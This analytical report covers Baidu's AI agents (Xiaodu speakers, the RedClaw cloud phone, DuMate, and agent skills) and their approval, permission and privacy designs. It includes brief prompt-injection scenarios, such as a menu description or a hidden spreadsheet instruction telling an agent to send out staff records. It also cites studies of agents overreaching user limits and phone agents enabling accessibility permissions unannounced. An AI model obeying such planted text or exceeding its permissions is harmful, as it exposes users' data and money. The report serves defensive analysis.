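青山 reported that in the coffee demonstration of 17 March, the employee called the speaker by name and asked for "the lobster" to place the order. That word probably had a practical purpose, since it could route the request to the agent instead of the ordinary assistant. Baidu explained only some of the stages that followed.

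| Stage | What the audience saw | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An employee spoke one sentence to the speaker | Whether the agent would have obeyed any other voice |
| App | The agent opened a suitable app | Where the app was running, and whose account it used |
| Choice | The agent selected a coffee, a hot Americano according to Samer | How it settled on the drink, the size and the branch |
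| Order | The agent placed the order | Whether anyone could check the price and the address first |
| Payment | Neither Reuters nor 青山 described one | Who pays, by what method and up to what amount |

The sentence that 青山 quotes asks only for "a coffee", so if the order was for a hot Americano, the detail came from somewhere else. The employee may have added it, the agent may have had a stored preference, or the model may have guessed. A person using the app would see the options and choose, but an agent on a speaker has to ask, which takes time, or decide by itself, which takes control away from the customer.

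Payment is easier for a company that controls more of the steps in a purchase. CNBC reported that users of Alibaba's chatbot Qwen could compare products and pay through Alipay without leaving the chat, and that Alibaba claimed more than 120 million orders through the app in six days that February. Alibaba runs the shops and the chatbot, and Alipay already has the customer's details. Xiaodu's agent was buying from another company, through an app that required a user to be logged in.

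A spoken confirmation could work well enough for ordering one coffee, since the speaker could read out the drink, price and address and wait for a yes. It would work poorly for approving the deletion of 40 emails, because few people could listen to the whole list and remember which ones to keep. Claw Times also noted that confirmations may be awkward through audio alone.

Speakers are better suited to questions that need several sources but no purchase. Suppose someone asks when to leave for an appointment. The agent first has to identify whose calendar to open. It finds a dentist's appointment across town at three o'clock, then checks the weather and traffic. Rain is heavy and traffic makes the journey 50 minutes long, so it can recommend leaving at two. An ordinary voice assistant might answer separate questions about the calendar, the rain and the roads, and leave the person to combine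 the answers. If the agent gets it wrong, the person may arrive late, but the agent has spent no money and deleted nothing.

### One microphone, several people

青山 reported Baidu's claim that the speaker turned the lobster from a personal tool into an assistant for the whole family. That is true in one sense, because a grandparent who would never install OpenClaw can talk to a speaker, and nobody has to unlock a phone.

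But an unlocked phone also identifies the user to the agent, because a phone normally belongs to one person and its apps hold that person's accounts. A speaker in the living room picks up the voices of parents, children, visitors and the television. If the agent treats them all alike, a child can order food on a parent's account and a guest can find out what is in the calendar.

OpenClaw's developers designed it for one person. A developer's tutorial, *小龙虾OpenClaw安装+QQ机器人+百炼免费模型教程*, reproduces the installer's notice that OpenClaw is "personal-by-default" and that "shared/multi-user use requires lock-down", which every user is prompted to accept. The harness adds memories and files to the context, which is convenient when they all belong to the person asking. In a shared home, however, the answer to one person's question could draw on another's messages. For example, an agent that has just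 helped one parent choose a birthday present might mention it when the other asks about recent orders.

Xiaodu could control access to personal accounts on a shared speaker in several ways, each with a drawback. The speaker could try to recognise each voice and open only that person's accounts, but voice recognition makes mistakes, particularly between relatives who sound alike, and recordings can fool it. The shared agent could be limited to harmless tasks such as weather and music, but people already had assistants for those. Or it could send a request for approval to the account holder's phone before each purchase or private answer. This last option is the safest for purchases, but the account holder would have to unlock a phone each time. Baidu did not say on 17 March which it would use.

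### What reached customers

青山 described the Xiaodu lobster as officially released on 17 March, but Reuters' *Baidu joins Chinas OpenClaw frenzy with new AI agents* described it as a plan with no date, which fits the later record better. The earliest firm date for agent features that customers could use on new Xiaodu devices is 8 September, almost six months later, and by then Baidu had changed the underlying technology.

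On that day Xiaodu announced that DuMate, which had been a desktop program in March, now supplied the agent abilities of its devices. Caijing (财经网) covered the launch in *百度搭子全面接入小度硬件，百度智能体进驻家庭空间*. DuMate interprets requests and schedules the steps, while Xiaodu's own assistant handles household tasks such as notifying family members. People can ask a Xiaodu device in one sentence to call a taxi, send someone on an errand, order a takeaway or look up tickets. The devices can now do more than order coffee, and they use DuMate instead of OpenClaw.

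The new family calendar avoids part of the identity problem by taking instructions through WeChat rather than the device's microphone. A parent links a WeChat bot to the household's Xiaodu screen and sends it text, pictures, voice messages or files. One of Xiaodu's examples is a message that tomorrow's swimming lesson has moved from eight o'clock to seven. The system checks for clashes, asks for confirmation if it finds one, updates the screen and notifies the relevant family members on WeChat. The linked account provides some evidence of who sent the instruction, which a voice in the living room does not. Clashes are also easier to check on a screen than in a spoken list. At launch, the calendar was available on two new devices, a smart display and a 32-inch portable screen.

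The question of who may ask for what is more serious with other features. A parent can tell a Xiaodu camera to watch a child doing homework, and the assistant then checks the child's posture and concentration, with reminders that escalate from the device to a phone notification to a WeChat call. The instruction affects someone other than the person who gave it. Older relatives can ask a smart display about their medicines and medical reports without a son or daughter looking things up, but anyone in the room can hear the answer.

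辛文辉 (2026), writing for the technology site IT168, reported that Xiaodu reaches more than 55 million households. He quoted Xiaodu's chief executive, Li Ying, as saying that AI for the home has to handle many family members, devices and rooms at once, which requires a whole system and not just a few extra functions. The March demonstration lacked such a system. The September launch still did not settle whose account is charged when someone in the household asks for a takeaway.

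The enthusiasm for OpenClaw that had sold DuClaw faded by the end of the summer. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that China had many more active copies of OpenClaw than the United States in mid-March, but that the United States had more by 1 September. At about the same time, according to TechNode's *Baidu Cloud reportedly separates its AI agent and MaaS businesses* (2026), Baidu's cloud division renamed its platform product division the intelligent-agent division and moved the sale of access to models, known as model-as-a-service, out of it. DuClaw's subscription had combined an agent with a monthly supply of model calls, and it is unclear whether Baidu still sells the two together.

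## RedClaw and the rented cloud phone

RedClaw, Baidu's lobster agent for phones, operates a virtual phone that runs on a server, and the user's handset displays the virtual phone's screen. Baidu launched the app on 12 March 2026 as Red Finger Operator (红手指Operator). Deep News called it the world's first mobile lobster app. That can be true only of agents built on OpenClaw, because ByteDance had put its Doubao agent into a phone in December 2025.

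The app combines two agents. OpenClaw handles web and computer tasks, such as looking up information, while Operator taps and types inside Android apps. Operator is useful because many Chinese services sit inside phone apps that share little with outside software. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes the largest of these, WeChat and Alipay, as walled gardens that tend not to share data or connect to other services. When a service can't be reached from the web, Operator may still be able to use it through its app.

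### How the cloud phone works

Cloud phones are older than agents. TechRadar's *A Chinese company may have come up with the future of smartphones* describes an earlier Baidu app, Cloud Phone, which ran demanding games on Baidu's servers so that people with weak handsets could play them. Another cloud phone, Redfinger, has 4.4 million installs according to AppGoblin's *Redfinger*. Its listing advertises round-the-clock gaming, live-streaming and "social media account farming". The listing names Redfinger as the developer, so the app's relation to Baidu's app is unclear.

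The server runs Android and the installed apps, and streams video of the screen to the user's handset. When the user taps the video, the handset sends the tap's position to the server, where Android treats it as a touch on the screen. Like a remote player, an agent needs a view of the screen and a way to touch it.

Little is public about how Operator does this, but *PhoneHarness* (2026), a paper on a research system for phone agents, describes a common method. The model returns an action such as a tap, and a program translates it into a command for Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling an Android device from a computer. Other commands swipe, enter text, launch an app, take a screenshot, or fetch the UI tree, a structured list of the buttons and text on the screen. PhoneHarness also gives the agent command-line tools, because a fixed command is more predictable than a series of taps.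 RedClaw's split between OpenClaw and Operator follows a similar logic.

Deep News reported that the news outlet All-Weather Technology tested RedClaw in March and found that it used "qianfan" and "deepseek-v3.1-250821". The first label probably shows that the model ran on Baidu's Qianfan platform. The second names a DeepSeek model, apparently the version of 21 August 2025, which was almost seven months old by then. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepts text but not images, so Operator must either give it the screen as text, such as a UI tree, or use another model to interpret the picture.

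### Ordering lunch

Before the agent can order anything, the user has to sign in to a delivery app on the cloud phone. UCloud's *Real-Time Price Comparison · Smart Recommendations* describes a similar step for its own agent, which compares takeaway prices on cloud phones. Users first sign in to their own JD, Taobao and Meituan accounts and enter a delivery address.

Suppose a RedClaw user has done the same, and asks for beef noodles from a well-reviewed shop near the office for under 40 yuan. The work could go as follows:

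1. OpenClaw searches the web for reviews and picks a shop.
2. Operator opens the delivery app on the cloud phone, taps the search box and types the shop's name.
3. The app lists three branches. The model chooses the one nearest to the saved address.
4. Operator opens the menu and taps the beef noodles. The app asks how spicy they should be and then advertises a drink, and each of these screens needs another call to the model.
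5. The checkout page shows 32 yuan for the noodles and 5 yuan for delivery. RedClaw stops, and the user checks the order on their handset before paying.

If the saved address is the user's home, the model will take the wrong branch at the third step, and the later steps will look normal. For a train ticket, the first pause should come earlier, when the app asks for the passenger's identity number.

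In the March test, RedClaw was able to use apps to order meals and book tickets. Deep News gave no success rate, timings or app names, and no fuller independent trial has appeared, so it is unknown how often such orders succeed.

Deep News considered delay the most noticeable drawback, because a cloud phone adds network time and the server has to schedule the virtual device. Its contrast with the "instant responses" of a local agent overstates the difference, since an agent on the user's own computer usually waits for a remote model too. If the noodle order takes 15 model calls of five seconds each, the model takes 75 seconds, while an extra 0.2 seconds of network time at each screen adds only three seconds. The user will notice the network delay more when taking over by hand, because every tap has to travel to the server and back.

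Cost is a harder problem for Baidu. A cloud phone that stays on for one customer takes up computing power all day, even if the customer only places a two-minute order, which fills about 0.14% of that time. Deep News expected the provider to subsidise these phones, restrict their use, or price them by level of service. Suspending idle phones would save money, but an agent on a suspended phone could not watch overnight for a cheaper ticket.

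### What the isolation protects

Baidu describes three layers of isolation, which separate RedClaw from the user's handset, one customer from another, and one task from the next.

The strongest separation is between RedClaw and the user's handset. RedClaw runs entirely on the cloud phone and neither reads data stored on the handset nor asks for permission to do so. Users can partly check this in their phone's settings, which list each app's permissions. Agents that work directly on a handset can see far more. Sacks recounts a Chinese study of six smartphones whose AI agents turned on accessibility permissions, which are designed to help people with disabilities, without notifying the user. These permissions exposed everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chat logs, and some phones left them on after the task.

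Baidu gives each customer an exclusive cloud phone and encrypts each task's data to keep information from passing between tasks. Customers have to take both measures on trust. Apps can still carry information from one task to the next. A delivery app, for example, normally stays signed in and keeps a list of past orders, so the next task that opens it has access to the account and the orders. Encryption also cannot hide data from a task in progress, because the model needs to read the screen.

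Like DuClaw's hosting, the three layers do not protect the accounts the user has opened on the cloud phone. If the model picks the wrong button, it can cancel a real order or message a real contact. Prompt injection also remains possible, since a shop can write an instruction into its menu description and the model will read it along with the prices.

All of this data is also exposed to the provider. *PrivacyGuard* (2026) places a privacy boundary at the point where a screen leaves the user's device for a remote model. A RedClaw user crosses that boundary by signing in, because from then on the app and its contents are on the server.

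Some researchers are trying to keep more of the user's data on the handset. PrivacyGuard replaces personal details with placeholders before the cloud model receives the screen, and a program on the phone restores the details when a command returns. It completed the task in 14 of 16 runs on a Xiaomi phone. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model on the handset that can hand a task to a larger cloud model when it goes off course. In a pilot, a privacy check blocked the handover because credentials were on the screen. The cloud model's help raised the small model's score on a test of Android tasks by a third. Both designs, however, give up RedClaw's main protection, which is keeping the agent off the phone that holds the user's photos and messages.

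### When the user has to approve

RedClaw shows the user each step and pauses at any that is private or needs authorisation until the user confirms or takes over. This depends on the software recognising those steps, and Baidu has not explained how it does so. A payment page is easy to identify, but a chat message that gives away someone's home address is harder to catch because it looks much like any other message.

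The pause also depends on the user's attention. People's experience with agents on computers supports Deep News's worry about passive confirmation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that handle files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. So a user who has approved 50 orders has not necessarily agreed to let RedClaw stop asking.

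One possible remedy is to let people set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people with no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user requested. One group approved actions one at a time, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

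The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they gave the weakest protection. People who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later, and then they often said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, users had approved 133.

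This result complicates the simplest account of approval fatigue, that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence about an agent that asks hundreds of times. Still, it suggests that RedClaw would gain little from asking less often unless its questions also became easier to judge.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what a prompt should contain by having 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

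| What the reviewer was shown | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

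Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the plausible range for the gain included zero. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the short description.

For the noodle order, a prompt that says only "Pay 37 yuan?" would hide the address mistake. A better one would show the address, the branch and the original request next to the price. RedClaw's running display of steps resembles the experiment's log, which helped but left the reviewer to connect the steps. Both studies used simulated tasks, so the rates may differ when people spend their own money.

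### Apps that refuse agents

An agent that taps through an app also needs the app to accept it, and the experience of ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant, which uses the same technique, suggests that many apps will not. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that within days of the assistant's release on the Nubia M153 in December 2025, users who tried to run WeChat with it saw a warning about an abnormal login environment and were logged out. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls may have reacted. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) explains that the assistant imitated human interactions in ways that set off such controls. According to Sacks, banks had a particular difficulty because they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

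ByteDance responded in September 2026 with a protocol that lets developers accept or refuse automated use of an app, or of particular pages and actions within it. During a 30-day notice period, the assistant would operate only apps whose developers had agreed. On 16 September, a National Business Daily reporter tried the assistant on a new Nubia phone and could not get it to order food in Meituan, shop in Taobao or act inside WeChat (*“豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026).

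By the end of the notice period, 151 apps had refused. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) attributes 65 of them to Tencent's group, 23 to Alibaba's and 11 to Meituan's. Alipay, several banks and the three largest telecoms operators also refused. Users can still open all these apps by hand.

The list does not include the apps' reasons. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests that shopping companies worry about who is responsible for a mistaken payment, banks about identity checks, and game companies about cheating. Commercial motives are also likely. If an agent compares products and chooses one, Taobao may still make the sale but loses the chance to show the customer recommendations and advertisements.

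These refusals apply to Doubao, and no comparable list for RedClaw has appeared. App operators may be more suspicious of RedClaw, because they could object to the cloud phone as well as the tapping. Those that fight fake accounts have reason to distrust devices openly marketed for account farming. Apps can also flag a device when no agent is operating them. In late September, some owners of the new Nubia phone received device warnings when they signed in to the game Honor of Kings and were then logged out. ByteDance's team said its assistant had not operated the game, and the cause remains unconfirmed.

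Tencent prefers to admit agents by invitation. In June, WeChat began to let the developers of its mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, authorise AI to use their services. *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符小茵, 2026) lists Meituan, JD, KFC and the taxi company Didi among the first testers. A developer can give the AI a dedicated function for placing orders, which avoids the screens and pop-ups that slow Operator down and leaves Tencent and the developer in control of which agents get in. The Standard quoted Zac Cheah, co-founder of the Singapore platform Pundi AI, as saying that Chinese users' comfort with "super-app ecosystems" helped OpenClaw-style tools spread, but the owners of those super-apps now decide how much such tools can do.

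### RedClaw after March

Public information about RedClaw becomes scarce soon after its launch. Baidu has published no user numbers, and it is unclear whether the app is still being developed or which models it now uses.

On 29 June, OpenClaw's own developers released apps for iPhone and Android, described in 智东西's *用手机“养龙虾”，OpenClaw首推独立App！* (2026). The app pairs with a gateway that the user runs. With the user's permission, the agent can use the phone's camera, location, photos, contacts and calendar, which gives it access to the personal data that RedClaw was designed to leave alone. The user approves or rejects high-risk actions on the phone. The app is free, but users pay for the model unless they run a free one locally. Early users reported crashes.

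## DuMate on the desktop

DuMate works on the user's own computer, which DuClaw and RedClaw cannot reach. It sorts and converts files, cleans and joins data, fills in forms, and makes documents and presentations. By May it could also read the screen and operate other programs, as Baidu (2026) announced at its developer conference. DuMate opens the user's original files instead of uploaded copies, so its mistakes can damage those originals.

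### What people ask it to do

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 test tasks built from the anonymised sessions of real DuMate users, which give some idea of what people do with the program. Of these tasks, 148 involved writing or editing text, 89 programming, 71 creating or editing office documents, 64 searching the web and 40 reading documents. Most tasks mixed several of these. The sample leans towards harder work because the researchers dropped single-message conversations and sessions in which the agent made little use of tools or files.

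Since July, DuMate has also been able to open web pages, click through them and collect information while the user watches. To fill in an expense form, it would read the date and amount on a receipt and type them into the matching fields. Pressing "submit" sends the data off the computer, so DuMate should ask the user first.

Video editing is much less well documented. In July Baidu added a package for people who run social media accounts. *日均提问次数暴增 20 倍！百度搭子宣布重磅升级，企业版同步发布* (成, 2026) lists the package's functions, which include choosing topics, drafting scripts and storyboards for short videos, and helping with publication. None of the listed functions involves cutting footage. Baidu offers "intelligent editing" in Yijing, a separate product that makes videos with digital presenters, but Yijing was not among the services that Baidu described in May as integrated into DuMate. No public example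 shows DuMate trimming a clip with a command-line video tool, though an agent that can run programs could in principle do so.

### Three spreadsheets and a presentation

Suppose a sales manager has a folder of third-quarter figures from branches in Beijing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, and asks DuMate for one combined workbook and an eight-slide presentation. The model first makes a call to list the folder and finds four files, because Chengdu sent a corrected version and nobody removed the old one. It then reads the first rows of each file and sees that Chengdu reports sales in units of 10,000 yuan, while the other branches use yuan.

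Retyping several thousand rows would use many tokens and risk errors, so the model writes a short program, which the harness runs in the sandbox. The program converts Chengdu's figures, gives all the dates the same format, removes repeated orders and saves the result as a new workbook. The model then receives only the program's output, perhaps the number of rows and a total for each branch. This saves tokens, but a strange value in row 2,000 can go unnoticed.

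With the totals in its context, the model drafts an outline for the slides, and other tools turn the outline into a presentation with charts. According to 成, Baidu improved the templates, illustrations, layout and charts in July to make the presentations easier to edit. The manager opens the file, changes a heading and checks the numbers.

Some mistakes would be obvious at that point. If the program had ignored Chengdu's different unit, sales of 3.2 million yuan would have become 320 yuan, and the branch would have almost vanished from the chart. But using the old Chengdu file might change the total by only 2%, and the manager would have to compare the figures with the branch's own records to find the mistake.

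DuMate has made errors of both kinds on real tasks. In one case that Niu and colleagues examined, it had to write a report for investors from Word documents and keep every figure consistent with them. It gave the trading lot size as 2,000 shares, but the reference figure was 2,500. In another case, it produced 20 slides, spent the rest of its 30 minutes checking whether text overflowed by a few pixels, and ran out of time before exporting the slides or their inspection report. The user lost half an hour over the missing slides, but a wrong lot size in a finished report could reach an investor. According to the Chinese technology news site ITBear, Baidu connected DuMate in August to a data-analysis tool that lets users trace conclusions, though this helps only if someone does it before sending the report.

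### How far DuMate is OpenClaw

Sources disagree about DuMate's origin. On 17 March, China Electronics News called it Baidu's own new development, while The Standard included it in a report on the "OpenClaw-based products" of Chinese companies. Publicity for the general release on 22 and 23 March presented DuMate as a full enterprise version of OpenClaw.

Later technical papers support China Electronics News's account. In August, Niu and colleagues tested DuMate 1.0.59 and OpenClaw 2026.7.1-2 as separate systems, each with its own control loop and rules for using tools. Several of these researchers work at Baidu, so they were in a position to know how DuMate was built. With the same base model, Claude Opus 4.8, DuMate averaged 1,039 seconds per task and OpenClaw averaged 300, a larger gap than one would expect if DuMate were OpenClaw with a new interface. *DuMate-DeepResearch* (Yan, Xu and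 colleagues, 2026) describes DuMate's research agent, which is built on Qianfan Agent Foundry, Baidu's platform for developing agents.

DuMate most likely has its own harness, modelled on OpenClaw, though Baidu may have reused some of OpenClaw's code, as anyone can. "Enterprise version of OpenClaw" was most likely a sales description. In March, when people were queueing to have OpenClaw installed, customers could tell from that phrase what kind of program to expect.

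Because of this difference, DuMate does not automatically share security flaws in OpenClaw's gateway, and OpenClaw updates will not fix flaws in DuMate. Prompt injection is a threat to both.

### The four safeguards

Baidu gave DuMate a pre-installed sandbox, compulsory approval for certain actions, per-folder permissions, and an audit record. These features match fairly well the principles of trustworthy operations, controlled permissions and traceable risks in a guide to OpenClaw-type agents from China's AI industry alliance, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟 (2026).

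Suppose the Chengdu spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to find the company's staff records and send them to an outside address. If the manager has given DuMate access only to the sales folder, the folder permission should block the search. It would not protect the customers' phone numbers in the sales files, because DuMate needs access to those files. A manager who gets tired of adding folders one by one may also give DuMate the whole Documents folder, which would expose the staff records.

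A folder rule that checks only tool calls has a gap, because the agent can write and run programs. The harness may check a single call to run a program, which may then try to open a hundred files. A sandbox closes this gap if the operating system blocks access to anything outside the permitted area. Such a sandbox would also stop code in a malicious skill from changing system files.

How well it does so depends on details that Baidu has not made public. LanMate's *Sandbox and File Protection*, the documentation for another desktop agent, shows how much these details can vary. LanMate uses a different mechanism on each operating system. On Windows, it runs commands as a "low-integrity process", which cannot change most of the user's files but can, by default, read many of them. Such a sandbox would stop a malicious skill from damaging a document, but not necessarily from copying it. LanMate's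 separate file protection also limits only writing.

A command sandbox can do little to restrict programs the agent operates through the screen. If DuMate clicks "send" in the manager's mail program, the program sends the message with the manager's permissions.

Approval is compulsory for deleting files, changing the system and sending data out. In the Chengdu case, the manager would see a request to send data to an unfamiliar address and could refuse. But the harness has to detect the action first. Saving a new workbook under an existing file's name destroys the old contents without deleting a file, and a program can delete files as one of many steps. An agent can also send data out by opening a web page whose address contains, for example, a customer's phone number.

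OpenAI's desktop app, by contrast, asks before it uses the internet at all or leaves the current workspace. Inside the workspace, it can edit files and run routine commands without asking. These are the rules in the mode that OpenAI's documentation recommends for most tasks. They need less interpretation than a list of dangerous actions, but they also mean more prompts for someone whose work involves the web. Research on other agents has found a risk that users approve such prompts out of habit.

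Someone must also be present to give approval. On 20 September, Baidu added scheduled tasks to projects in DuMate's enterprise edition, according to Releasebot's *Baidu Cloud Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's update notices. If a task that starts at three in the morning needs to send a file, DuMate must either wait until the user wakes up or rely on permission given in advance, and it is unclear which it does.

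Users also need to be able to interrupt DuMate when they spot a mistake. Since 12 November, enterprise users have been able to send new instructions during a task, which DuMate queues and carries out in order. This works for requests such as adding a ninth slide, but an instruction to stop deleting files has to take effect immediately, so users need a separate control for it.

After a leak, the audit record could help the company find out which file contained the hidden instruction and where the data went, but it does not prevent leaks by itself. To help trace a leak, it has to include what the agent's programs did as well as the calls that started them, because an entry such as "ran a program to join the spreadsheets" would not reveal the theft. On 9 September, the enterprise edition gained a dashboard that shows the number of model calls, token use, response times and stability. An administrator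 can use it to find a model that keeps failing, but the theft of a customer list would hardly change those figures.

By May, DuMate had received the highest grade in two security tests at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to *百度搭子DuMate一天连登PinchBench与DeepResearch双榜首,成全球最能打的龙虾* (青山, 2026). The article doesn't name the tests, so the grades don't show which attacks DuMate can resist. The grades also apply to a version that Baidu has since replaced many times.

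### What stays on the computer

DuMate divides its work between the user's computer and Baidu's cloud. In the design 青山 described on 8 May, the harness determines what the user wants from each new request and how sensitive the request is. It keeps privacy-related operations on the computer and sends complex reasoning to the cloud, without asking the user to switch between them.

Renaming scanned passports is private and simple, so it stays on the computer. Comparing public market reports is complex but not private, so it goes to the cloud. A payroll analysis is both private and complex, and the published description has no rule for it. The harness could send the cloud model only the column names and have it write a program that calculates average pay by department. The program would run on the computer, and only the averages would go back to the model. But if the model requests the rows and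 the harness sends them, the salaries go to the cloud as part of the context, even though the "operation" of opening the file was local.

If the harness mistakes a private file for a harmless one, the contents reach a server and the user cannot take them back. Mistaking a harmless file for a private one does less harm. The task may take longer or produce a weaker result, but the user can run it again. A cautious system would therefore keep a file on the computer when it is unsure whether the file is private.

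The harness judges the request when it arrives, before the agent has opened any files, which makes mistakes more likely. "Summarise the files in this folder" sounds harmless, but the thirtieth file may be a list of employees' identity numbers. Checking each file as the agent opens it would help. But even if that check were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, there would be a one-in-three chance that at least one file in a folder of 40 private files would go to the cloud by mistake.

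The harness also assembles the context separately for each step. It uses the meaning of the task and the user's past behaviour to predict what background the model will need, and leaves out the rest. For the sales presentation, it might include the company's slide template but not last week's conversation about train tickets. A shorter context uses fewer tokens and is less likely to need the compression that probably lost Summer Yue's instruction.

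Selection can also lose an instruction. If the harness predicts that "never overwrite the originals" is irrelevant to making slides, the model will not receive it. The added background can also defeat the sensitivity check, because a harmless new task might go to the cloud with a detail from an earlier private task unless the harness has kept the earlier task's label on that detail.

The 10 July upgrade let the harness send each task to a sandbox in the cloud, a sandbox on the computer, or a chat mode, which is presumably for questions that need no tools. It chooses based on the task's need for computing power, speed or data security. 成 reported that average task time fell by 20% and "token utilisation" rose by 25%, but did not define the second figure. If it means that the same number of tokens does 25% more work, each task needs 20% fewer tokens.

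The same upgrade let users start a report on the computer, continue it on the phone and download the result there. Downloading it puts a copy outside the office computer, however the report is labelled.

On 18 October, users of the enterprise edition gained a choice between cloud and local execution, so they can override the harness's selection. This setting determines where the agent carries out the task, but the base model may still run elsewhere. On 21 November, Baidu added Alibaba's Qwen-4 Max to the edition's models. If a user selects that model and "local", the context is almost certainly still sent to a server, because models of that class do not run on office computers.

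### From an early version to an office platform

| Date in 2026 | Release | Technical change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | General release | Desktop program with the four safeguards |
| 13 May | Mobile edition | Tasks synchronised between phone and PC |
| June | iPhone app | Added to the existing Android version |
| July | New core engine; personal upgrade and enterprise edition on 10 July | Automatic routing, shared memory, web browsing, better slides |
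| 27 August | Industry packages | Links to Baidu's tools for building apps and analysing data |
| 18 September | Enterprise 1.0.79 | Projects in which colleagues share tasks and context |
| 18 October | Enterprise 1.0.86 | Choice of cloud or local execution |
| 8 November | Enterprise 1.0.90 | Linux version, contract review |
| 12 November | Enterprise 1.0.91 | Queued instructions, tools for building agents |
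| 26 November | Enterprise 1.0.97 | File library opens from the workbench |

In May, Baidu called the March release a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version a company considers worth releasing. TechNode (2026) described the May event as DuMate's official debut, although people had already been giving the early version access to their files for seven weeks.

The phone app let users send tasks to their computer from anywhere, but it did not turn DuMate into another RedClaw. ITBear's *百度搭子DuMate登陆苹果App Store，多端协同开启AI协作新体验* (2026) reported the iPhone version in June. If the computer is switched off, a task sent to it can use only what is already in the cloud.

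Baidu revised the program quickly. In May, 青山 reported that a new version came out every day. Baidu later updated the enterprise edition less often, going from 1.0.77 on 9 September to 1.0.97 on 26 November, but one version about every four days is still fast for a company that tests software before employees use it.

From late August, Baidu concentrated on specialised work. Caixin's *Baidu Shifts AI Agent Dumate Toward Industry-Specific Workflows* (2026) reported that the company released 15 industry packages on 27 August. On 7 September, ITBear cited unnamed sources as saying that Baidu had merged its programming assistant Comate into DuMate. But two days later Baidu began offering the two for joint purchase, so Comate still had its own name and place in the price list.

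The Linux version, released on 8 November, runs on Ubuntu and on two Chinese systems common in government offices, UOS and Kylin. The 12 November release let administrators build their own agents and keep the agents' passwords and keys in a central store. A central store is easier to guard than OpenClaw's plain-text settings files, but someone who broke into it could take the keys of every agent in the company.

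## Baidu services that agents can call

People can use Baidu's skills without using any of its agents. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can add Baidu search with one command, and the agent can then search Baidu whenever it needs to. The skills cover search, Baidu's encyclopaedia, academic papers, shopping, app building, algorithm design and marketing.

### Inside a skill

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that OpenClaw has four core tools, which read files, write them, edit them and run commands. A skill's instructions alone are often enough, because a model that can run any command may only need to be told which one to use. *Context Matters* (2026) found that 44.1% of ClawHub skills have at least one script, compared with 12 to 16% in three other collections.

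SKILL.md opens with a short header. SkillsMP's *Baidu Search* reproduces the header of Baidu's search skill, which contains a name, a description and a list of requirements. The description names Baidu's search engine and includes the instruction "Use for live information, documentation, or research topics". The skill requires the programming language Python and a Baidu API key. OpenClaw checks these requirements when it loads its skills and leaves out any skill that the computer cannot run.

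At the start of a task, the model normally has only each skill's name, description and location in its context. It opens the full instructions if the description fits the request. This saves tokens, since 50 skills with 1,000 tokens of instructions each would otherwise add 50,000 tokens to every call. But a good skill may go unused if its description is vague.

Some developers therefore write forceful descriptions. The description of Baidu's data-analysis skill for FaMou, its algorithm-design service, states that the agent must use the skill even when the user only asks for a quick look at some data. If the user has also installed a competing skill with a less forceful description, that wording could determine which one the model picks.

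### A search request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks their lobster whether Beijing changed its rules for electric bicycles this week. The base model's training ended months ago, so it has to look this up. With Baidu's search skill, the agent could answer in three model calls:

1. The model matches the question to the skill's description and returns a call to read SKILL.md. The file gives the command for a search and its three settings: the query, the number of results (10 by default, 50 at most) and a time range.
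2. The model returns a call to run the skill's script, `search.py`, with a query about electric bicycles and the value `pw`, which limits results to the past seven days. The script sends the query to Baidu's AI Search service, and the harness adds the results to the context.
3. The model writes an answer from the results. If they are poor, it can search again with different words.

The settings come from *baidu-search*, a skills.sh catalogue page with the skill's text. According to another version on skills.sh, Baidu's server returns structured results instead of the page a person would see. The script reads the API key from the computer's environment variables, so the key does not need to be in the model's context.

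One of Baidu's examples contains a stray comma that JSON, the format for the settings, does not allow. A model that copied the example exactly would probably get an error and need another call to correct it. More seriously, the search results may contain a prompt injection.

The user also sends Baidu every query. In an audit of a third-party skill for the same service, ClawHub's *Baidu API Search* (2026) recommends using a separate key and monitoring the quota. The free allowance is 100 queries a day, according to the skills.sh page for another third-party version. An agent that makes ten searches per research task would reach that limit after ten tasks.

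### The other skills

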